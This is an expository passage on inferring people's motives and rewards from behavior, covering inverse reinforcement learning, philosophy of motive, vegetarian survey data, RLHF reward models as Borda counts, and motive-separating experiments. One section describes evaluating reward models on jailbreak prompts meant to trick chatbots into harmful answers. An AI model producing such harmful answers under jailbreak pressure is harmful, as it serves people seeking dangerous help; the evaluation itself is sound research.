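Other people can be part of the surroundings too. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Its main application is a ranger planning patrols and a poacher deciding where to hunt.

Suppose a ranger divides her time evenly between the north and south of a park. Two poachers each gain 1 more from hunting in the north. One doesn't care about meeting the ranger, while the other loses 10 if he meets her. The risk of meeting her is the same in both places, so if both men are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, each goes north 73% of the time. If the ranger starts spending 80% of her time in the north, the fearless poacher will still go there 73% of the time, but the fearful one will go less than 1% of the time. If she never changed her patrols, she could not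 learn whether they deter anyone.

An uneven split that never changes doesn't solve the problem. If the ranger always spends 60% of her time in the north, a fearless poacher who gains 1 more there behaves exactly like a fearful one who gains 3 more there. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no fixed strategy lets the leader learn enough to choose well, even with unlimited observations.

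They propose a method that repeatedly picks the leader's strategy expected to reveal most about the follower's rewards. After K observations, the leader's loss from acting on the inferred rewards is roughly proportional to 1/√K, so quadrupling the observations roughly halves it. No method can guarantee a much faster rate. In a simulated park, their method did about as well as or better than all the alternatives they tried, including some that had the advantage of observing both sides already playing well-chosen strategies. A real poacher might notice that the ranger is experimenting and change his behavior to mislead her, a possibility their model leaves out.

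### Predictions that do not need a unique reward

The ranger needs to know only enough about a poacher's motives to plan her patrols. Similarly, economists studying taxes and subsidies ask what people would do, or how well off they would be, under different conditions. They call these questions counterfactuals. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, show that economists can answer some counterfactual questions from people's choices even when those choices don't determine the rewards.

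Suppose the commuters' employer pays a bonus of 2 for each day that ends at home, and the discount factor is again 0.5. Clara and David both start staying at home. They respond in the same way because their rewards differ by potential shaping both before and after the bonus. Each also gains 2 in total discounted reward, wherever they start, so an observer can predict how much the bonus will help David without knowing how unhappy he was. If the employer instead withdrew an option that both of them had, they would again respond in the same way, because shaping lowers the value of every remaining option in a state by the same amount.

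By contrast, a tax of half of any reward for going to the office takes 0.5 from Clara, and she still goes. It takes 3 from David, which reduces the value of going from 2 to −1, so he stays at home. To predict the effect of this tax, the observer would need to know the size of each person's reward, which their earlier choices don't reveal.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, find that choices give a single answer to only a narrow set of counterfactual questions. For other questions, such as those about average welfare, they calculate a range of possible answers and show how mild assumptions can narrow it. Suppose an observer assumes that a day at home is worth 0 to a commuter and that staying at the office for a day is worth more than −2. Every reward function that satisfies these assumptions and fits the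 commuter's past behavior predicts that someone who starts at home will keep going to the office despite the tax. The observer can therefore make this prediction without knowing the rewards. The prediction would be wrong about David, for whom a day at the office is worth −4, so the observer needs separate evidence that the office is worth more than −2.

Rolland and colleagues give an exact rule for predicting behavior in a new environment. If observing the agent in that environment would not rule out any more reward functions, then every reward function that fits the earlier observations already gives the right policy there. In one simulation, wind pushed an agent around a grid. The agent had no control over the wind, so its rewards could not be fully identified. But after observing it under four wind patterns, the researchers inferred a wrong reward function that still gave the best policy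 for a new pattern.

Skalse and Abate prove that, without a condition of this kind, a reward function that fits an agent's behavior in one environment may be useless in another, even if the discount factor has barely changed or actions have slightly different effects in a single state. This holds for all three standard behavioral models. Some reward functions that fit the same behavior can rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment, which is the largest difference the scale allows. The only exception for the discount factor is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next, because patience then makes no difference.

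As with small errors in the observer's model, this is a worst case that allows rewards of any size. The potential separating David's rewards from Clara's is only 10, so the two would still make the same best choices if the discount factor rose from 0.5 to 0.55.

A machine may also be able to act well without identifying the rewards. Amin and colleagues imagine a machine that performs a series of tasks for someone whose general values, such as courtesy to pedestrians, are unknown. For each task it proposes a plan. If the plan is clearly worse than what the person would do, the person demonstrates a better one. The machine tracks a region containing all the reward functions that fit the demonstrations, and it plans as if the one at the center were true. Each mistake shrinks the region's volume, by at least 4% if there are ten unknown rewards.

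The number of mistakes therefore has a limit, however many tasks there are and whoever chooses them. If the tasks are all alike, the machine may never learn most of the person's values, but it won't need them for those tasks. The guarantee depends on the person noticing bad plans and demonstrating good ones, and it doesn't rule out a fatal mistake.

### Motives that agree in every possible situation

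Amin and Singh say that behaviorally equivalent reward functions are just different ways of representing the same incentives. Philosophers disagree about whether something similar is true of motives. If two motives would lead to the same actions in every possible situation, including those nobody will ever face, it isn't obvious that they differ.

Such pairs are rarer than they first seem. Velleman's two shopkeepers act differently when a stranger comes in who will never return, and Clara's salary and her friends give her different reasons on a day when her friends are away. A closer match would be a shopkeeper who is honest out of duty and another who is honest only to please God and is certain that God commands exactly what duty requires. They would still behave differently if the second man changed his mind about God, so we have to suppose that nothing could change his mind.

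The philosopher Daniel Dennett would probably say there is no further fact about what moves these two men. In *True Believers* (1981), he argues that to have beliefs and desires is simply to be something whose behavior we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he accepts that two interpretations of a person might predict equally well, and that no deeper fact would then make one of them the true one.

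David Lewis also thought that interpretation tells us what someone believes and wants, but he thought a good interpretation must do more than predict behavior. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl determine what Karl believes and desires. A good interpretation must make sense of what Karl does and give him beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone with his history. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), Lewis compares a basic desire to live long with a desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. He holds that we should attribute the ordinary desire even if both fit the behavior. The same principle rules out an anti-rational Clara, which a preference for simplicity could not do. It doesn't obviously help with the shopkeepers, since duty and the wish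 to please God are both reasonable motives.

Other philosophers think that the inner causes of an action matter in themselves. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson points out that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform it, without performing it for that reason. He concludes that the reason someone acts on must be a cause of the action. Suppose Clara likes her salary and has promised her mother to keep the job, and either reason alone would be enough to make her go to work. One Tuesday she remembers the promise and goes because of it, without thinking about money. Facts about what she would do in other situations don't seem to determine which reason she acted on that morning.

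Ned Block makes a more general case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous list its programmers wrote in advance. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thinks it would have no intelligence of its own. If he is right, two things can behave alike in every possible conversation even though only one of them is intelligent. A shopkeeper who looked up each action in a complete list of honest ones would arguably have no sense of duty either.

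But not every inner difference is a difference in motive. Suppose one robot gives the office a score of 1 and home a score of 0, and goes wherever the score is higher. Another gives the office −1 and home 0, and goes wherever the score is lower. Both go to the office. An engineer could find different numbers in their memories, but it would be odd to say that the second robot hates the office and is bad at avoiding it. The numbers mean something different in each robot because each uses them differently. Anyone who thinks inner causes matter has to say which ones matter, and the answer will probably depend in part on what those causes normally lead to.

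Michael Stocker's *The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories* (1976) has an example in which the inner difference clearly seems to matter. A friend visits you in hospital, and you are grateful until you realize that he came out of duty, not because he cares about you. Dennett could reply that a dutiful visitor would behave differently from an affectionate one in some situation, perhaps if a nurse told him he couldn't come in. That is probably true of real visitors, but even if the two would behave the same in every situation, many people would still rather have the affectionate friend.

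One view may be right about values and the other about motives. A person's values show in how they act across many situations, so two people who would act alike in all of them plausibly share the same values. But a motive belongs to a particular act, and Davidson's argument gives good reason to think that it depends on what happened inside the person at the time.

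## Survey evidence that people who act alike have different motives

Researchers who ask people why they do something usually get several answers. Motive heterogeneity means differences in motive among people who behave in the same way. Vegetarians, for example, follow similar diets for largely unrelated reasons. Someone may avoid meat for her health without being concerned about animals. Most of the evidence is self-reported, and people may be wrong about their own motives.

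### Why vegetarians avoid meat

Rothgerber (2014), in *Horizontal Hostility among Non-Meat Eaters*, surveyed 431 vegetarians and vegans, most of them readers of an American vegetarian organization's website and newsletters. Of the 159 vegetarians, 90 avoided meat mainly for ethical reasons, meaning harm to animals or the environment. The other 69 did so for their health, or for health and ethics equally. The 272 vegans, who avoid all animal products, split in almost the same proportion, with 159 in the ethical group and 113 in the health group. Learning that someone in this sample had also given up milk and eggs would therefore tell an observer almost nothing about her motive, since it would raise the odds that the motive was ethical by only 3%.

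Other surveys find a similar mixture. Dai and Leung (2024), in *Motivations matter*, asked 266 American vegetarians for their main reason. Animal rights or the environment came first for 137 and physical health or weight for 93, while 36 gave another reason, such as religion or taste. Wirnitzer, Tanous and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, motivations, lifestyle preferences, and basic health behavior*, report on 70 vegetarian teachers and school principals in Austria surveyed in 2019 and 2020. The main motive was animal welfare for 40%, health for 37% and taste for 10%. These samples are too small or too self-selected to give reliable shares for vegetarians in general, but no single motive reached 60% in any of them.

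Asking for one main reason can make people look more different than they are. *Reducing meat consumption*, a German survey from 2025, let 2,438 adults who at least sometimes avoided meat choose several of six reasons, and they chose three on average. Health was a reason for 87%, the climate and environment for 78%, and animal welfare for 69%. Motives can also change while the diet stays much the same. In *Beliefs and behaviours associated with vegetarian, vegan, and gluten-free diets among Canadians*, 12% of 166 people said their reasons for keeping to a diet differed from their reasons for starting it. One had become vegan to eat less during a period of disordered eating, and years later was a vegetarian who simply found meat unappealing.

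If most people have several motives, researchers need evidence that the motives are distinct. To look for it, Hopwood, Bleidorn and colleagues (2020), in *Health, environmental, and animal rights motives for vegetarian eating*, surveyed 1,006 American students, 1,004 American online workers and 5,478 Dutch adults. Participants rated the importance of 15 possible reasons to eat less meat on a scale from 1 to 7. Four of the reasons concern health (such as "I want to live a long time"), five concern the environment ("Eating meat is bad for the planet") and six concern animal rights ("Animals do not have to suffer").

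Ratings of the 15 reasons formed three clusters, one for each motive, in all three samples and in both languages. If the ratings had reflected only whether people liked the idea of vegetarian food, all 15 would have risen and fallen together. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation between the health motive and either of the others was between 0.27 and 0.49. The environmental and animal-rights motives were harder to separate, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.70.

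Almost all of these participants ate meat, so the ratings mostly show which reasons people find attractive, not why vegetarians became vegetarian. When 1,826 of the Americans ranked the three motives, 75% put health first. But the 97 vegans in the three samples differed from the other participants mainly in how much they cared about the environment and animals, and less in how much they cared about health.

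Jaeger, Andersen and Prescott (2026), in *Omnivores, Flexitarians, Vegetarians, and Vegans Attach Different Importance to Eleven Motives*, find the same contrast in 5,111 British adults. To stop people from calling everything important, they repeatedly showed them five motives for choosing food and asked which was most important and which was least. A motive's score could range from −5 (always chosen as least important) to +5 (always chosen as most important). Animal welfare averaged −0.9 among people with no dietary restrictions and 2.3 among vegetarians who eat eggs and milk. The two groups barely differed on health, which averaged 1.1 and 1.2 respectively.

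People who eat differently can have similar motives too. Müssig, Pfeiler and Egloff (2022), in *Why They Eat What They Eat*, asked Germans about 18 motives and compared those who ate meat or fish with those who ate neither. Both groups put the motives in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87 in one study and 0.96 in another. Liking the food and staying healthy were among the top four for both groups. Knowing that someone cares about taste and health is therefore of little help in predicting whether she eats meat.

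Researchers can also miss a motive by leaving it out of the survey. In *Self-Reported Adherence to Vegetarian and Vegan Diets*, Gimpfl, Rohm and colleagues (2025) asked 1,503 adults in Bavaria to rate 15 eating motives, and concluded that health was driving the move away from meat more than concern for the environment. The 15 motives did not include animal welfare, so participants could not report it.

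### Whether the motive predicts anything else

Someone who only wanted to predict vegetarians' behavior could ignore their motives if health vegetarians and ethical vegetarians were alike in everything else they did. Hopwood and colleagues looked for differences in 207 characteristics, including personality, values, hobbies and religion. In all three samples, 16 of these were specifically but weakly related to the health motive, among them an agreeable personality and the value people placed on hard work and family security. Only membership in an environmental organization was specifically related to the environmental motive, and none was specifically related to the animal-rights motive.

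The motives were more useful for predicting how people respond to an argument. Hopwood and colleagues showed another 739 students three flyers for a vegan diet, one for each motive, and asked questions such as whether the flyer made them want to be vegan. The environmental motive correlated at 0.45 with liking the environmental flyer, and the animal-rights motive at 0.42 with liking the animal-rights flyer. The health motive correlated at only 0.17 with liking the health flyer, and this nearly disappeared once the researchers controlled for the other two motives. The flyers therefore roughly distinguished the two ethical motives but not the health motive. The researchers measured only attitudes and did not check what anyone ate afterwards.

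Motives also affect how vegetarians and vegans see one another. Rothgerber asked participants to rate other groups from 1 to 7. Among those who did not have to rate meat eaters first, ethical vegans gave ethical vegetarians 5.6 and health vegetarians 4.9. Health vegans gave the same two groups 5.6 and 5.4, and across the whole survey health vegans did not reliably favor either group. Rothgerber also cites earlier research in which ethical vegetarians were more likely than health vegetarians to become vegan and to feed their pets a vegetarian diet. Pet food separates the motives well because a pet's diet does not affect its owner's health.

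Dai and Leung found fewer differences. Their health vegetarians were more preoccupied with eating healthily, averaging 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4 compared with 2.4 for ethical vegetarians, and they followed their own food rules more rigidly. The two groups did not differ reliably in how well they kept to their diet, how often they helped other people or how depressed they were, but the sample could have been too small to detect small differences. Participants' diets also varied, since the researchers counted people who ate fish, or meat up to once a week, as vegetarians.

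In *If There Are Restrictions Within the Restrictions*, a 2025 interview study about distinguishing vegetarianism from eating disorders, participants described health motives as a possible warning sign, partly because "health" can mean losing weight. They thought concern for animals or a family tradition was more likely to indicate a genuine commitment to the diet. Someone who cares about vegetarians' welfare may therefore need to know their motives, since a doctor might worry about only one of two patients who eat the same food.

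### Volunteers and polite chatbot users

Volunteers who do the same work also have different reasons for it. In 1998 the psychologists Gil Clary, Mark Snyder and colleagues published the Volunteer Functions Inventory, a questionnaire about six motives for volunteering: acting on one's values, learning, social ties, career, relief from personal troubles and self-esteem. They found that volunteers were more satisfied when the work gave them what they had come for. Motives therefore help predict how satisfied people will be with the same work. A hospital that offers its volunteers letters of recommendation, for example, will please those who want a career in medicine more than those who come for company.

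A smaller example is politeness to chatbots. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, an article on one of Future's own websites, reports that 67% of American AI users are polite to AI, and that 18% of those say this is because they fear a robot uprising. In Britain the figures are 71% and 17%. In both countries, then, about 12% of AI users are polite out of fear, though the article gives the figure as 12% of respondents. Only about half of the respondents use AI, so about 6% of everyone surveyed, or some 60 people, gave this reason.

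The other polite users said politeness is simply nice or right. These two reasons account for 100% of polite users, which leaves out anyone who is polite to get better answers, a motive the same article mentions. Impolite users were also divided. In the United States, two fifths saw no point in courtesy, and the rest wanted to keep their requests short.

TechRadar reports no other differences in how these groups behave. Convincing people that chatbots keep no record of who was rude to them might separate the groups, since those who are polite out of fear might then stop saying "please". But a company that only wants its chatbot to understand polite requests doesn't need to know why people make them.

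### Sixty health vegetarians and forty who care about animals

A learner that treats people with different motives as one group can do well for years and then make mistakes when a new option appears. Suppose an AI system helps a canteen choose meals for 100 vegetarians who have always eaten identical food. Sixty avoid meat for their health and forty because they care about animals. The canteen now considers a very salty burger made of cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal. If these are their only concerns, the sixty will refuse the burger and the forty will eat it.

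If the system has learned the rule "no meat", it will predict that nobody eats the burger and be wrong about forty people; if it has learned "no slaughter", it will predict that everyone does and be wrong about sixty. Both rules fit every earlier meal. If the system is given the 60 to 40 split but not which people are in which group, it can order the right number of burgers. But its best prediction for any one person is a refusal, which will be wrong 40 times out of 100. It could avoid all of these errors by finding out each person's motive.

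Real vegetarians are probably less willing to eat cultured meat. In *Investigating the market for cultivated meat as pet food*, 16% of 238 vegetarians and vegans said they would eat it and 65% said they would not. The published figures don't separate these respondents by motive, so they can't confirm that those who care about animals are more willing to eat it.

Suppose the canteen asks each person to choose between the burger and a lentil stew, and records the choices anonymously. Sixty choose the stew and forty choose the burger. The canteen can't conclude that it has two groups of customers, because other populations would give the same result.

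| What the 100 people are like | Choices of stew | People who change their answer if asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60 always want the stew and 40 always want the burger | 60% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers, and picks the stew 60% of the time | 60% | 48% |
| 20 always want the stew and 80 have no preference, so they pick at random | 60% | 40% |

The canteen should serve both dishes to the first population, while the third would mostly be content with whichever is cheaper. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous either-or choices reveal only the overall split, however many people answer. Asking the same people twice shows how much of the split is lasting disagreement, if they answer afresh each time. Letting them say "no preference" shows how many have none. The canteen would need both kinds of question to find out everything in the table. Even then,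 it would not know whether the forty people who reliably want the burger care about animals or like salty food.

### Why pooled comparisons amount to a Borda count

Chatbot developers often pool choices in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing a over b is

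P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / [exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))]

where u is the score. This is the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent with two options and β = 1. For the canteen, it puts the stew's score above the burger's by log(60/40), or about 0.41. That describes one person with a mild preference for stew, and none of the 100 people is like that.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the learner's data. Examples are a person's motive, income, mood that day, or the instructions she received. They prove that when a learner fits Bradley–Terry scores to such data, it ranks the options by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, averaged over all its opponents.

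The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a learner that can give each option any score. Its simplest form has two steps.

1. The scores fit the data best when the derivative of the fit with respect to each score is zero. This happens when each option's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins.
2. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, because the model expects it to do better against every opponent. It must therefore also have more actual wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by Borda count.

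The scores only have to match the totals, and they can be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose the canteen adds a cultured sausage even saltier than the burger. The sixty health vegetarians rank the stew first, the burger second and the sausage third. The forty others have missed meat and don't mind salt, so they rank the burger first, the sausage second and the stew third.

| Comparison | Actual choices | Prediction from the best-fitting scores |
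|---|---|---|
| Stew over burger | 60% | 42% |
| Stew over sausage | 60% | 78% |
| Burger over sausage | 100% | 82% |

The burger wins 40% of its comparisons with the stew and 100% of those with the sausage, for a Borda count of 0.7. The stew's is 0.6 and the sausage's is 0.2. The burger scores highest, although 60 of the 100 people prefer the stew to the burger. Before the canteen added the sausage, which is nobody's first choice, the stew scored higher. More data would not correct this, because no set of single scores fits all three rows. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda's rule, which can reject an option that beats every other one head to head.

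The learner does rank the burger and the sausage correctly, and theory predicts this. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the same theorem to show that pooling preserves the order of two options whenever all the hidden contexts agree on it. Pooling people with different motives is therefore harmless for choices where those motives favor the same option, such as the choice between lentils and beef on the canteen's old menu.

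People can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty health vegetarians pretended to prefer the sausage to the burger, the burger's Borda count would fall to 0.4, the sausage's would rise to 0.5, and the stew would come first with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who rate a chatbot's answers have the same incentive.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose each health vegetarian would be 1 unit worse off with the burger than with the stew, and each of the other forty would be 5 units better off. The burger is better on average, by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 units. If the forty gained only 1 unit each, the stew would be better on average, by 0.2 units, yet everyone would make the same choices as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons like these. *Direct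 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the result to people who choose with random errors, if the learner has no information about who made each choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, government aid for low-income students. The chatbot will mention the grants less often if the company trains it on everyone's comparisons. Most users gain a little from this, while poorer students may not learn how to afford college.

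Pooling isn't always this bad. If hidden context only adds random noise of the same kind to every option, the Borda ranking and the average ranking agree. Borda's rule also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which hurts the poorer students but could protect everyone else from a small group of fanatics. Real reward models only approximate the rule. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, they learn from a sparse sample of comparisons and have to generalize to answers nobody has compared.

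### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a learner give each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version of their method, distributional preference learning, the scores of an option a follow a bell curve with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). The probability of choosing a over b is then

P(a over b) = Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

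where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, people choose a 92% of the time. If both standard deviations are 2, they choose it only 64% of the time. The learner can therefore account for a divided vote by widening the curves, without concluding that the options are about equally good. A second version replaces the bell curve with a list of possible scores and a probability for each.

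The researchers tested both versions on a public set of comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had collected. For half of the comparisons, people had been asked to choose the more helpful answer, and for the other half the less harmful one. The learner did not know which instruction applied, so the instruction was hidden context. With the bell-curve version, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the learner saw only the helpfulness half, and 77% when it saw only the harmlessness half. When the halves were mixed, the figure fell to 53%, which correctly indicated that something was missing from the data.

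They then used jailbreak prompts, which are worded to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the learner scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one. The results below for ranges of scores come from the second version.

| How the learner scores answers | Comparisons it learned from | Harmful answer scored higher | Correct about which answer is more helpful |
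|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of scores, judged by the lowest 1% | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging answers by their worst plausible score. When the researchers judged answers by the average instead, using a range of scores did worse than using a single score. Judging by the worst plausible score penalizes any answer that people might strongly object to. For example, an answer explaining which tools cut down a stop sign is helpful but harmful, so its scores vary widely and the worst ones are very low.

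This works well when one side's objection ought to prevail, as it should with harmful answers. It is less useful for the canteen, where caution would mean serving all 100 people the dish whose critics object less strongly. The range of scores also doesn't show what the disagreement is about or who is on which side. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't settle when the method estimates the range accurately, and the result of Saravanan and colleagues gives a reason to doubt its accuracy. When the only data are anonymous choices, a wide range for the burger could mean two groups with firm preferences or 100 people who can't decide.

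Richer data can remove some of this uncertainty. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the types of people behind them, and that a learner needs rankings of at least three options. Suppose half of the canteen's customers rank the stew first, the burger second and the sausage third, and the other half rank them in reverse. The customers then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the burger first, the stew second and the sausage third, and the other half ranked them in reverse. A full ranking from each customer would distinguish the two populations.

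A learner can also keep track of who made each choice. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) divides what a reward model learns about each user into a part shared by the whole population and a part specific to that user. The method recovered individual differences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. For the vegetarians, the shared part might be an aversion to ordinary meat, and the individual parts an aversion to salt or to slaughter. But a method like this can separate people only if their choices differ. If it learned from the canteen's old records, it would give all 100 vegetarians the same individual part, and it could not begin to separate them until someone offered them the burger.

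## Experiments that separate one motive from another

The salty burger helps separate the possible motives of the canteen's vegetarians, and psychologists and economists design such tests on purpose. A test can work even if neither motive predicts an action with certainty, as long as one makes the action more likely than the other does.

Suppose a customer who doesn't know the local coins hands a shopkeeper her purse and asks him to take what she owes, and nobody could detect cheating. Suppose also that a dutiful shopkeeper would take the right amount 95% of the time, while a prudent one, who is normally honest only to protect his reputation, would do so 20% of the time. If the odds that this shopkeeper is dutiful start at 1 to 3, one honest act multiplies them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which raises the probability that he is dutiful from 25% to 61%. A second honest act, if independent of the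 first, raises it to 88%, and a third to 97%. A thousand ordinary sales would have left it at 25%, because both types of shopkeeper are equally honest in them. A single theft would be more informative than a single honest act, because it multiplies the starting odds by 0.05/0.80, or 1/16, and lowers the probability from 25% to 2%.

These figures assume that the shopkeeper believes he is safe. Suppose instead that he suspects half of these customers of being inspectors, and that both the prudent man and the dutiful man are honest with a suspected inspector 99% of the time. The prudent man is now honest in about 60% of cases and the dutiful man in 97%. One honest act then raises the probability that the shopkeeper is dutiful to only 35%.

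### Helping when it is easy to leave

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, review a decade of experiments on whether people ever help others for the others' own sake. They call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is another person's welfare and egoistic if that goal is one's own welfare. Helping often serves both goals, so a single act can't show which one is ultimate. Their example is Suzie, who is unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets and she invites John instead, which suggests that she was attentive to Frank because she wanted to go to the concert.

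Batson's best-known experiments gave some participants a way to relieve their own distress without helping. Participants watched someone who seemed to be suffering from a series of electric shocks, and they could offer to take the remaining shocks themselves. The experimenters told some of them that they would have to keep watching if they refused, and told others that they could leave. Someone who helps only to end her own distress should leave when she can, but leaving would not achieve the goal of someone who wants the victim's suffering to end.

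In the first of these experiments, published in 1981, Batson and four colleagues studied 44 women. To vary the women's empathy, they described the victim's values and interests as either similar to the participant's own or different from them.

| Victim | Volunteers when leaving was easy | Volunteers when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the participant (low empathy) | 2 of 11 | 7 of 11 |
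| Similar to the participant (high empathy) | 10 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Being able to leave easily greatly reduced helping among women with little empathy but not among those with more. The groups were tiny, but Batson and Shaw report the same pattern in more than half a dozen experiments with this design.

Relief from distress is only one egoistic motive, and the researchers tested others separately. To test whether people volunteer to avoid guilt, they let participants volunteer for the shocks but required them to pass a qualifying task first. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer and then fail on purpose, if the task is hard enough that nobody would blame her. Participants with little empathy did worse when they believed that most students failed the task than when they believed that most passed, while those with strong empathy did better.

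People may also help because they look forward to sharing the victim's relief. *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991) reports three experiments on this motive. In two of them, participants chose whether to hear again from a person in need after learning that her chance of improving was 20%, 50% or 80%. People who wanted to share her joy should have chosen to hear from her more often as the chance rose. According to Batson and Shaw, participants with strong empathy showed no such trend.

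The psychologist Robert Cialdini suggested that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Researchers can test this by promising some participants a pleasant experience whether or not they help, which should make them less likely to help if he is right. Cialdini and a colleague claimed that one such experiment supported their explanation, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. In two similar experiments by Batson's group, people with strong empathy still helped. Batson and Shaw conclude that Cialdini is probably wrong about sadness, but add that "we may be the ones who are wrong".

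### Cialdini's objection and Batson's reply

*Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (Cialdini, Brown and colleagues, 1997) objects to testing egoistic motives one at a time. Suppose guilt moves people to help in one experiment and sadness does in another. If a researcher removes sadness from the first and guilt from the second, people will still help in both, even though they are all acting egoistically.

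They also proposed a rival explanation, oneness. They argue that when we feel close to someone, we see part of ourselves in that person, so helping them is not selfless. In their first study, 90 students thought about a near stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative, and imagined that this person had just been evicted. The students said how much help they would give, from nothing to a free home, and rated their empathy and their oneness with the person. The amount of help they offered had a correlation of 0.45 with empathy and 0.76 with oneness. Once the researchers accounted for gender and the other feelings, oneness explained a further 30% of the variation in help, and empathy less than 1%. The pattern was the same in two more studies, which added orphaned children and a stranded caller who needed a phone.

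This analysis considers several motives at once, as the objection requires, but it is weak evidence about what causes helping. The students reported what they would do in an imaginary situation. They rated oneness by choosing a pair of overlapping circles to represent the relationship and by saying how readily they would use "we" for themselves and the other person. People are likely to report more overlap with a sister than with a stranger, and to do more for her, whatever their motive. It is also unclear whether oneness is egoistic. A mother who sees herself in her child may still have the child's welfare as her ultimate goal.

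Batson and colleagues (1997) replied with two experiments in *Is empathy-induced helping due to self-other merging*. All participants heard about a young woman in need. The researchers asked half to imagine her feelings and half to remain objective, so they could vary empathy without comparing relatives with strangers. They concluded that self-other merging did not explain why empathy increased helping.

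Neuberg and colleagues (1997), on Cialdini's side of the debate, argued in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* that Batson's new experiments failed three requirements for a proper test. Researchers must consider the plausible alternatives to altruism, measure them reliably, and check that empathy still predicts helping after controlling for them. They also argued that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. Batson's evidence seems strong against the idea that empathic people help only to escape their own distress. It is weaker as proof of altruism, because that conclusion depends on ruling out every other egoistic explanation.

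### Warning people that a fundraiser is coming

Someone who gives money to a fundraiser at the door may be glad to give, or may simply dislike saying no. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports a field experiment designed to separate these motives. Fundraisers went to more than 7,000 households near Chicago. Some households received no warning, while others found a flyer on the door the day before that gave the time of the visit. People who like giving could use the flyer to make sure they were at home, and people who dislike refusing could use it to avoid the fundraiser.

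The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25%. When it included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42%, mostly because there were fewer donations under $10. The economists estimated that saying no to a fundraiser cost people the equivalent of $3.80 when the charity was local and $1.40 when it was in another state. They also estimated that the campaigns left the people approached worse off on average. Donation totals alone would not have revealed this, because they don't distinguish willing gifts from reluctant ones.

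### Four ways to repay a stranger

Trust games have a similar ambiguity. In the usual version, an investor sends some of her tokens to a second player, the trustee. The experimenter multiplies them by four, and the trustee decides how many to return. Many trustees return half. They may want both players to end up equal, or they may feel guilty about disappointing an investor who expects half.

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated these motives by hiding the multiplier. The investor always believes that it is four. The trustee knows that it is really two in a quarter of the rounds, four in half of them and six in the remaining quarter. If the investor sends all 10 of her tokens, each motive predicts the following repayments.

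| Trustee's aim | Multiplier of 2 | Multiplier of 4 | Multiplier of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the players equal (inequity aversion) | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Return what the investor expects (guilt aversion) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Follow whichever of these two rules is cheaper (moral opportunism) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Keep everything (greed) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers fitted a model of these motives to the choices of 57 participants, who played as trustees in a brain scanner. They classified 24 as mainly inequity-averse, 5 as guilt-averse, 21 as moral opportunists and 7 as greedy. In the rounds with a multiplier of four, the first three groups did not differ reliably in how much they returned, so these 50 people would have looked alike in an ordinary trust game. A repeat of the experiment with 102 participants produced a similar mix. Individuals were also consistent, since a model fitted to some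 of a person's choices predicted the others well.

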